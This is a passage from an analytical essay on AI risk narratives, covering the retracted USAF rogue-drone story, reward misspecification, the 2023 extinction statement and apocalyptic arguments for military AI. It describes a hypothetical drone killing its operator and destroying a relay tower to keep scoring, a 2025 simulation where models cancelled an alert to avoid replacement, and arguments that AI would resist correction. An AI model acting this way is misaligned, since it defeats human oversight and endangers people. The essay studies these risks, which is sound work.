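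As they reported it, the air force had trained a drone in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final yes or no. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to. "So what did it do? It killed the operator", Hamilton said. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

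The passage attracted little attention for about a week, then spread quickly on June 1. The software developer Willison (2023) quoted it on his blog that evening and later added a correction. Vice ran the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". An air force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, told Insider that the service had not conducted any such simulation and that the colonel's comments "were meant to be anecdotal".

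On June 2 the society added a notice to its summary, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The War Zone added the denials to *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, an article that had first treated the test as real. Its reporter wondered whether the air force's press office would even know about an obscure test at a base in Florida, a reasonable doubt until Hamilton withdrew the claim. Nobody has established where the thought experiment came from, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023).

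The correction spread less widely than the story. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) found people still sharing the story after the correction, one with the comment "Literally, Skynet". Serbia's public broadcaster had run the story, and SeeCheck's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023) reported on June 20 that many media outlets in the Balkans had not passed on Hamilton's clarification. Reuters labelled the story "missing context" because an officer really had told it, while Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, rated the claim false.

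### Why people believed it

Editors had good reasons to believe Hamilton that had nothing to do with *The Terminator*. He ran the air force's AI testing, he was involved with F-16s that could fly themselves, and he said "we were training it", as if describing his own work. A respectable professional society had published his words. Military officers also usually play down such dangers, so Hamilton seemed to be speaking against his own interest when he volunteered an embarrassing failure.

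The timing also helped. In March the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter about powerful AI, and the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* notes several warnings in the days before the story broke. One came from Yoshua Bengio, a prizewinning pioneer of the field, who said the military should not have AI at all. Readers already knew the plot from films, and the society's heading referred to a particular one.

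But a few telephone calls would have raised doubts. The BBC's reporter spent several hours that morning talking to experts in defence and AI, and all of them were very sceptical. The summary also left out important technical details, such as which software the air force had used, how many times the drone had attacked its operator, and why anyone had given it the ability to do so. A simulated drone can only destroy what the programmers have made destructible, so somebody would have had to include the operator and the tower as possible targets. This suggests that the test was designed to provoke the behaviour.

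In the same way, a film can spread without any sign that it is fiction. So many viewers of *Slaughterbots* asked whether it was real that a fact-checking site published *Slaughterbots Video Shows Future of Autonomous Drone Weaponry*, with the verdict "Fiction!" Eight years later, a clip was circulating on X, and users added a note identifying it as a short film (Birdwatch Archive, 2025). The makers had imitated a product launch and a news broadcast to make their point vivid, and a clip of either looks genuine without Russell's closing speech.

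### The problem with the drone's score

Hamilton's story describes a real difficulty, which researchers call reward misspecification or specification gaming. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and comes to favour those that raise its score, which may not be the ones its designers intended. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat crashed and caught fire, but it scored more than human players without finishing the race.

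Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. A drone that obeys scores 70. If it kills the operator first, nobody can forbid anything and it scores 100. If the designers subtract 50 points for killing the operator, that plan scores only 50 and obeying becomes the better choice. But destroying the communication tower carries no penalty and still yields 100. The penalty deters one way of silencing the operator, but the drone still scores more if it silences the operator another way.

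The example depends on whether the drone may fire when it hears nothing, which Hamilton's account leaves unclear. If it needs explicit approval for each attack, it can earn no points once the operator is dead or the tower is broken. The War Zone similarly asked how a drone that needed human approval could have attacked anyone, and why the designers hadn't made it impossible for the drone to fire at its own side. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer, told the BBC that aircraft builders always include a second, conventionally programmed computer that can "pull the plug" when the first behaves strangely.

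These are good answers for a drone with one weapon and a short list of permitted actions. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because its designers cannot list in advance everything it might do to get around a restriction. Requiring approval would also reward such an agent for misleading the person who gives it. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others have worked on this problem using a mathematical model called the "off-switch game". They showed that a machine that is unsure what people want can have a reason to let them switch it off, because it can learn about its goal from their decision. The drone in the story is certain about its goal, so it would learn nothing about that goal from an operator's refusal.

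Hamilton said in his correction that the air force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible. He was partly right, because a thought experiment can show that a scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour. But it takes real experiments to learn how often a trained system would discover that behaviour and whether ordinary testing would catch it. In one such experiment in 2025, Anthropic put language models in an invented company where an executive who planned to replace them was trapped in a room without enough oxygen. Most of the models cancelled the emergency alert in at least some runs. Anthropic called the set-up extremely contrived and published it as a simulation.

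### When fiction helps planners and when it misleads them

Armed forces use fiction deliberately. The society's summary of the London conference covers Hamilton's talk and then one by Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown, an American officer on exchange with the Royal Air Force. Brown was using short stories about future operations to raise questions for decision-makers. Bächle and Bareis describe "red teaming", in which planners draw on invented futures, and trace war games back to at least the nineteenth century. According to *The Ultimate Human-Machine Fusion?*, the novelist August Cole told a military conference in 2018 that fiction can uncover blind spots.

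*Slaughterbots* replaced a vague fear of Skynet with a particular weapon, buyer and victim, which let Scharre list its assumptions and dispute them one by one. Within three months, readers of *IEEE Spectrum* had a better account of the disagreement than the film alone could give them. Future Tense Fiction, a series from Arizona State University, publishes stories alongside essays that respond to them. Small Wars Journal's *What happens When AI replaces Human Judgement?* (2026) discusses one pair, a story by Andrew Liptak and an essay by Candace Rondeaux, about people who hand decisions to automated systems they don't understand.

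The film's plot, however, depends on all its assumptions holding at once, and viewers who have just watched a massacre may not notice how many there are. If each of the four that Scharre lists had an even and independent chance of being right, all four would hold only one time in sixteen. The real figure would probably be higher, since mass production makes theft and smuggling easier. Vivid stories also tend to be about new dangers rather than familiar ones. A film about human drone pilots chasing pedestrians through Kherson would have been a better forecast than *Slaughterbots*, but diplomats discussing autonomy would have had little reason to watch it.

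*Weaponized AI Narratives*, an August 2026 preprint, compares the risks in science fiction about armed AI with the technical features of known weapons. It treats fiction as "speculative modelling", a way to use extreme cases to study how human control erodes. It concludes that today's autonomous weapons carry serious military, legal and ethical risks but are too limited to be an existential threat on their own. That could change if designers combined strategic autonomy, the ability to operate in large networks and growing independence from human oversight.

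This fits what is known about Ukraine, where drones increasingly find targets but do not set the war's aims. But the comparison covers only weapons, so it offers no reassurance about general-purpose AI systems. It also takes its ethical framework from *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. The encyclical may help readers decide what to value, but it is not evidence about what machines can do.

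Hamilton's story could have been a good exercise if he had introduced it as one. Officers could have asked what the drone should do when it receives no signal, and who should be able to change its scoring. Because the story was presented to the public as a real event, people mostly asked whether it had happened. Once it was clear that it hadn't, sceptics could treat the whole problem of badly specified goals as more science fiction.

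## The 2023 statement on extinction from AI

On May 30, 2023, two days before Colonel Hamilton's rogue drone made headlines, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures had signed it, calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a "global priority" and comparing that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no story and describes no machine, but within five months the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had both read it out in speeches.

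### Who signed, and what they left open

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, headed the list of signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed as well, so the people warning of extinction included those building the most advanced systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. The signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia and India, according to the center's newsletter.

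The statement was a securitizing move in the Copenhagen School's terms, because its signatories named a threat to survival and held positions that most people respect on the subject. The referent object is presumably humanity, although the statement doesn't specify whose extinction it means.

The organizers aimed the statement at other experts as well as governments and the public. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble explaining this was more than twice as long as the statement. Experts found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the organizers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many shared them. A researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking like a crank, and a public list of eminent colleagues removes much of that fear. In the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, the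 organizers said they hoped to bring the subject into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without embarrassment.

The signatories did not call for any particular measure by governments or companies. Their statement also gives no probability or date for extinction and no account of how it would happen. One signatory might have been thinking of loss of control over AI, and another of a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

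This vagueness probably explains why so many different people could sign. In an open letter two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed it.

The call to make the risk a "global priority" is also fairly ordinary. Governments deal with pandemics and nuclear weapons mostly through agencies, budgets and treaties, and only occasionally through emergency powers. The signatories used the language of survival to ask for what the Copenhagen School would call politicization, meaning that officials should start treating the issue as their responsibility.

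### The reasons behind the sentence

The statement contains no reasons, so the signatories' reasons have to be found elsewhere. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued in the press release that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI might cause extinction.

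One risk is misuse or accident. In 2022, researchers showed that an AI system built to find medicines could easily generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than known ones. Similar methods might work for viruses. People without training could also learn the necessary steps from language models, which would increase the number of people capable of an attack.

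The other is loss of control. The argument is that designers cannot specify exactly what they want, which is the difficulty behind Hamilton's story of the drone. Whatever goal a system ends up with, steps such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping the goal unchanged help it to reach that goal. It therefore has a reason to resist when people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it. If it is also much better than people at planning and persuasion, it may succeed. AI systems that help to improve AI could quickly lead to a system this capable.

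This argument gives the explanation that robot films leave out, and it doesn't require the machine to become conscious or hate people. But each step is open to dispute. A trained system may not pursue any goal so single-mindedly, and critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker reply that people can decide not to build a dangerous one. Others observe that an AI would depend on people for chips and electricity until somebody had automated the whole economy, so people would have many chances to stop before then.

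Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could get around most of these obstacles by manipulating markets and people. This partly assumes the conclusion, because they define a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, including manipulation. Their point about the earlier decisions is more convincing. People can refuse to build such a system only if somebody has the authority to refuse and uses it in time, which is a reason to make the risk a priority now.

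The signatories also don't need to think extinction is likely. *Big bang, low bar* defends the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eighty million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. In one well-known survey of machine learning researchers, the median probability given for outcomes such as extinction was 5 per cent. Such figures are opinions about something that has never happened, so the exact number deserves little weight. But a sceptic needs to be very confident to put the risk as low as people would accept from, say, a power station. If a system did escape control completely, people would not get another chance to control it.

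### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Government attitudes toward AI risk were already changing when the statement appeared. According to the center's newsletter, the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction a few months earlier, but the administration's new research plan called for work on existential risk. That plan came out a week before the statement, so the statement can't have caused it.

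Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the statement to the European Parliament in her State of the Union address on September 13, 2023, and spoke of "a narrowing window of opportunity". She proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one that assesses climate science, and asked the parliament to finish the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021.

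Rishi Sunak quoted the statement in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered at the Royal Society on October 26. He presented loss of control as a possibility only "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told listeners not to lose sleep over it. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of such risks. He chose "not to rush to regulate" and said Britain would instead set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, since companies should not be "marking their own homework". The statement had not specified any measures, and the one Sunak chose imposed no legal duties on anyone.

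A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government (2023), the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration on AI safety. Three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects closely related to human extinction, and the fourth with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers explained that other international bodies were already working on the harms of existing systems.

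The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that an existing taskforce would become the new, permanent institute. The United States founded its own institute at the same time, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed. Sunak's proposal for a scientific report led to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts led by Bengio published in January 2025. It covers a wide range of risks.

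On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's new Labour government, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) gave the same examples in a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later. His department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, as reported in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

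The institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, told The Independent that it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's speech, in which he promised work on everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The new name may also have been meant to please the American government, since the vice-president, JD Vance, had complained in Paris about "hand-wringing about safety" three days before Kyle's announcement.

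In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" and the United States replaced it with "standards", but neither government emphasized extinction when explaining the change. The institutes' work changed less than their names. The British institute, for example, launched a £15 million fund that July for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

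### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics objected to the statement within days. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to focus on known problems, such as biased training data, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League after finding that face recognition worked badly on darker skin, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention from the existing ones.

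This argument is serious because a parliament has limited time, and a person denied a loan or a job by a faulty algorithm cannot wait for a debate about superintelligence to end. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so a warning from famous scientists could draw attention away from less prominent complaints, though whether it does is an empirical question.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how existential risk narratives affect individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All belonged to a paid survey panel, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

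One group of participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

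The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for this, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
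| The same, on a 1 to 10 scale | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, on a 1 to 10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven results for immediate harm are positive, although most are too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses statistical significance and which Study 3 did not reproduce. Judging from Study 3's unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect there is probably between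 about −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as Study 2's is unlikely.

In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally. Extinction would presumably be worse than a wave of misinformation, so the similar ratings suggest that some participants did not take the question literally.

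The experiments are limited evidence of what happens in politics. Participants read five headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas the public had months of coverage in 2023. Participants could also rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. A finance ministry that gives money to one laboratory cannot spend it on another, and a committee that holds a hearing on extinction cannot use that afternoon for another subject. Hoes worded her claim carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

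Evidence about institutions is weaker but mostly supports the same conclusion. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt at length with discrimination, fraud and jobs. Swoboda and colleagues add that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite an earlier review which found that online searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown. Funding continued too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organization $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its largest previous grant. None of this shows what would have happened without the statement, and groups working on present harms might have received even more. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, although readers can check the evidence.

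Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and a well-known critic of AI hype, had once made the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the two camps had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were unwilling to cooperate.

The British institute is the best evidence for the opposing view. It grew out of the debate about extreme risks, and after fifteen months the government removed the study of bias from its remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, warned that this left no body clearly responsible for "a whole range of harms". But ministers justified the cut by citing crime and national security, not extinction, so a security agenda seems a more likely cause than the 2023 statement.

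*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, cites Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but describes the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unknown. Some measures do compete, as Swoboda and colleagues concede. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may do nothing to keep a future system under control. Other measures serve both camps. A week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a leading critic of the industry, to make developers legally liable for harm and to ensure that people can override an AI's decisions.

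### Does the warning serve the companies?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google forced out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, found it suspicious that people who invested heavily in AI were also warning about it. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors. Executives who warn about it look responsible and may get to write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In Scientific American, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna complained that too much of the research informing AI policy comes from corporate laboratories or industry-funded academics.

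Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains both the investment and the fear, which is surely the simpler account. They also point out that companies in dangerous industries usually play down risks, as tobacco and energy firms did. The claim does not fit many of the signatories either. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could criticize the company freely, and a professor of climate science gains little when OpenAI's value rises.

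The companies' later conduct is more informative than their leaders' signatures. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told the US Senate that a new agency should license powerful models. The month after the statement, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed, although the bill would have spared small rivals because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". Anthropic, by contrast, gave the Californian bill cautious support after amendments.

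OpenAI's record suggests that it was willing to warn of extinction in general but resisted several rules that might have followed from the warning. This supports part of the critics' suspicion. The companies got credit for candour, and the British government treated them as partners and promised not to rush legislation. But the record does not support the idea that the warning was a trick to obtain regulation. Stuart Russell, who also signed, wanted strict government rules rather than voluntary codes written by industry. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), he said that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies.

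Companies can also profit from the opposite message. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculation about the future should not crowd out present problems, which is almost word for word the distraction argument. Meta was giving away powerful models at the time and had reason to fear limits on their release. Neither Clegg's interests nor Altman's show how large the risk is.

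### Who gets to define the risk?

*Nature*'s editors also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion. People in poorer countries have particular reason to object. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but asks whose livelihoods the fear is meant to protect. It cites Kenya, where misinformation had done damage well before language models could produce it.

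The record of Bletchley partly supports this complaint. 28 countries agreed to the declaration, but far fewer took part in the session on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies or company divisions, from Amazon Web Services to xAI. China is not on the list, nor is any country in Africa or Latin America. The discussion of how to measure the danger was largely between the companies developing the models and their home governments.

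Some reliance on experts is hard to avoid, because whether a model can help somebody make nerve gas is a technical question that can't be settled by a vote. But Turing Award winners have no special authority on how much risk a society should accept or who should bear it, which are political questions. The experts also disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, thinks fears of extinction are badly mistaken. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, at least one group of leading experts must therefore be deeply wrong, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to either group.

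*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares how three camps define the problem, using one manifesto for each. It examines each manifesto's picture of the future, its values, and its views on science and on how much power people have to change course. Those who fear extinction are represented by *The Problem*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls for an international "off switch" for AI development. Those who want to speed AI up are represented by the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which the investor Marc Andreessen argues that more technology can solve any material problem. The critics of present harms are represented by the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded and which defends the right of communities to refuse a technology.

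Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. MIRI expects extinction, Andreessen expects abundance if regulators stay away, and DAIR expects inequality to deepen. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this determinism and recommend that governments watch what AI systems actually do and adjust the rules as they learn. They also note that Andreessen associates his opponents with Frankenstein and the Terminator, so science fiction is again used to dismiss a warning.

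The comparison is useful, but it applies the word "determinism" too loosely. MIRI's argument is a conditional warning, like a doctor telling a patient to stop smoking or expect lung disease, and such a warning is not fatalism. Watching and adjusting is also sound advice only for harms that leave time to adjust, and MIRI denies that there would be time. One text per camp is a small sample, and MIRI cannot represent all signatories of the 2023 statement, since most of them never asked for a worldwide halt. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that the study does not trace how any of these ideas reached officials.

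In a network analysis from January 2026, Guo and Zhang collected laws, orders and strategies on AI from the EU, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025. A program recorded which terms appeared together within a sliding fifteen-word window, then scored each pair. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they never appear apart.

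The term most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the EU's documents (0.52) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.38), followed by "reliability". In Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, it was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. The EU certifies a product, the United States tunes a system to perform reliably, and China supervises a service that might disturb social order. If so, an international agreement on "AI safety" may obscure that its signatories have not agreed on what they are governing.

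The European result is the firmest of the three. A word that occurs once falls into fifteen overlapping windows, and "health" falls into 975, so it must occur at least 65 times. In the American documents, "robustness" falls into exactly fifteen windows and shares fourteen of them with "safety", as it would if it occurred once, right beside "safety". "Reliability" also falls into fifteen. The American finding therefore seems to rest on one passage, and a slightly different choice of documents could have changed it. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts may differ from what officials do and that they studied only three powers over a short period.

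They start from the premise that all three governments have securitized AI, but their results fit that premise poorly, at least on extinction. None of the leading terms they list refers to extinction, and certifying products or filing paperwork with a regulator is ordinary administration. The signatories' warning helped put AI on the agenda, but officials then mostly dealt with it through existing procedures.

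### The demand in 2026

Rules in the EU and California now address some of the signatories' concerns. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. That September, Newsom signed a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. Several bills on frontier AI were before Congress at the start of December 2026, but none had become law.

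People who had signed the 2023 statement divided over a specific measure in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. A month earlier, some 200 scientists and politicians had asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments now look almost certain to miss.

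The statement placed the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so international action on those two risks offers a fair test of how far AI has become a global priority. Member states of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on pandemics in 2025, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has sent inspectors to nuclear sites for more than sixty years. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts on AI in August 2025, much as von der Leyen had proposed. The panel can assess the evidence, but it has no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a company from training a model.

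## Apocalyptic arguments for military AI

The signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction wanted governments to reduce the danger from AI. Others share their fear but conclude that their own country should build the most powerful military AI before an enemy does. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks that apocalyptic talk gives technology executives and investors power they should not have. Ben Zweibelson, who runs a strategy group at the US Space Command, wants the armed forces to turn such talk into a philosophy of war.

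### Schwarz's argument

Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with last things, such as death, judgement and the end of the world. Schwarz applies the word to technology in her section of the article by Csernatoni and colleagues.

Schwarz starts with Joachim of Fiore, an Italian abbot who died in 1202 and who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. If the world improves in stages, people can work out when the next stage is due and perhaps hurry it along. Following the historian David Noble, Schwarz argues that later thinkers dropped much of the theology but kept the idea that history advances in predictable stages, and came to see technology as the means of reaching a perfect future.

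Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, had made a similar case in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both kinds of writer are unhappy with bodily life in the present world and expect people to enter a better one in new bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, these bodies are machines that run copies of human minds. Geraci also argued that such promises brought their authors prestige and helped attract research money. The writers he studied mostly promised a kind of heaven, while the people Schwarz writes about also threaten doom, and some of them sell weapons.

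Schwarz also argues that anyone who claims to know how the world will end gains authority over what to do about it, including in defence. She adds that technology leaders tend to describe AI as a force with a will of its own, although they decide what to build. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has warned that AI could kill a great many people. In the same article, Marijn Hoijtink notes that Schmidt's company, White Stork, has tested AI-led drones in Ukraine.

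Schwarz then argues that apocalyptic talk shuts down debate. She borrows a term from the historian Frank Uekötter, who says such talk can "shock-frost" arguments that people ought to have openly. Someone who asks about drawbacks or alternatives seems to be wasting time that humanity does not have.

Finally, Schwarz says, religious talk about technology can excuse violence. She relies on the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Lifton found that some groups want to destroy the world to purify it. Schwarz concludes that such talk is "decidedly anti-democratic".

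The historical premise is the hardest to prove. A public health official who warns of a pandemic also describes a catastrophe, a way to be saved and experts who know that way, without taking any of this from scripture. Scholars of apocalypse may also be inclined to see apocalyptic thought in many places. *Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* notes that these scholars have found audiences eager to hear how their work bears on terrorism and nuclear war.

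### What the executives and investors said

Most of Schwarz's examples come from people who make or finance weapons. In October 2024 Founders Fund, an investment firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, held an "Apocalypse Ball". The firm suggested in its publicity that guests who were not trying to destroy the world might not be trying hard enough. Alex Karp, chief executive of the military software company Palantir, called his business a cult. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, talked about God's plan for technology. Katherine Boyle, whose firm has invested in Anduril, said that America must "win a war against evil ideologies". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, published eighteen theses, in the manner of Martin Luther, for a "Defense Reformation" and spoke of an undeclared state of emergency.

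These remarks are religious in tone, but few of them concern the end of the world, and a fancy-dress party is weak evidence of anyone's religious beliefs. Sankar's theses are mainly about procurement. He complains, for instance, that the Pentagon is the only buyer in its market and pays contractors their costs plus a profit. These complaints don't depend on any belief about the end of the world. Schwarz's point about the "emergency" is stronger, since Sankar's employer would probably gain from the reforms he proposes.

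Thiel fits her argument much better. He chairs Palantir, and *Vance’s Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are ‘Sleepwalking Into Armageddon’* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he predicted the world was "sleepwalking into Armageddon". In June 2025 he had told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk and offering regulation as the remedy. Douthat suggested that the military and surveillance technology Thiel invests in might be useful to an Antichrist. Thiel answered that he obviously did not think he was doing that.

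Thiel and Schwarz agree that people who claim to foresee the end can use the claim to take power. Schwarz applies this to investors like Thiel, and Thiel applies it to those who want to regulate AI. Their shared point may well be true, but it applies to everyone who gives such a warning, so it can't show whose warning is self-serving.

Schwarz also quotes Sam Altman's 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" for its promise of an indescribably bright future. In the same essay, Altman warns that if people don't build enough infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource that wars get fought over. That infrastructure includes the chips and power stations his company needs.

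Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic later clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, is a more awkward case for her. In "Machines of Loving Grace", also from 2024, he criticized AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thought it dangerous to see technological goals in religious terms. He also wanted a coalition of democracies to stay ahead in powerful AI and use it for military superiority, so one can evidently argue for winning an AI race without prophecy.

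### A philosophy of the last war

Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, uses the religious framing that Amodei avoids. He argues that what he calls the Free World needs a "techno-eschatological war philosophy." Marine Corps University Press published the article in February with a disclaimer that the views are his own.

Zweibelson builds on Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and peace researcher who wrote a long introduction to a 1968 edition of Clausewitz's *On War*. Clausewitz treated war as an instrument of policy, which states would presumably go on using. Rapoport also described an eschatological philosophy, in which history is heading for a final battle, after which there will be no more wars. Believers in Armageddon and Marxists who expect a world revolution both hold such a philosophy. Zweibelson adds to this group people who expect artificial general intelligence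 (AGI), by which he means a system far more intelligent than humans in every useful field. He thinks the years from 2027 to 2030 may be decisive. AGI might end war by solving the problems people fight about, or by leaving nobody able to fight.

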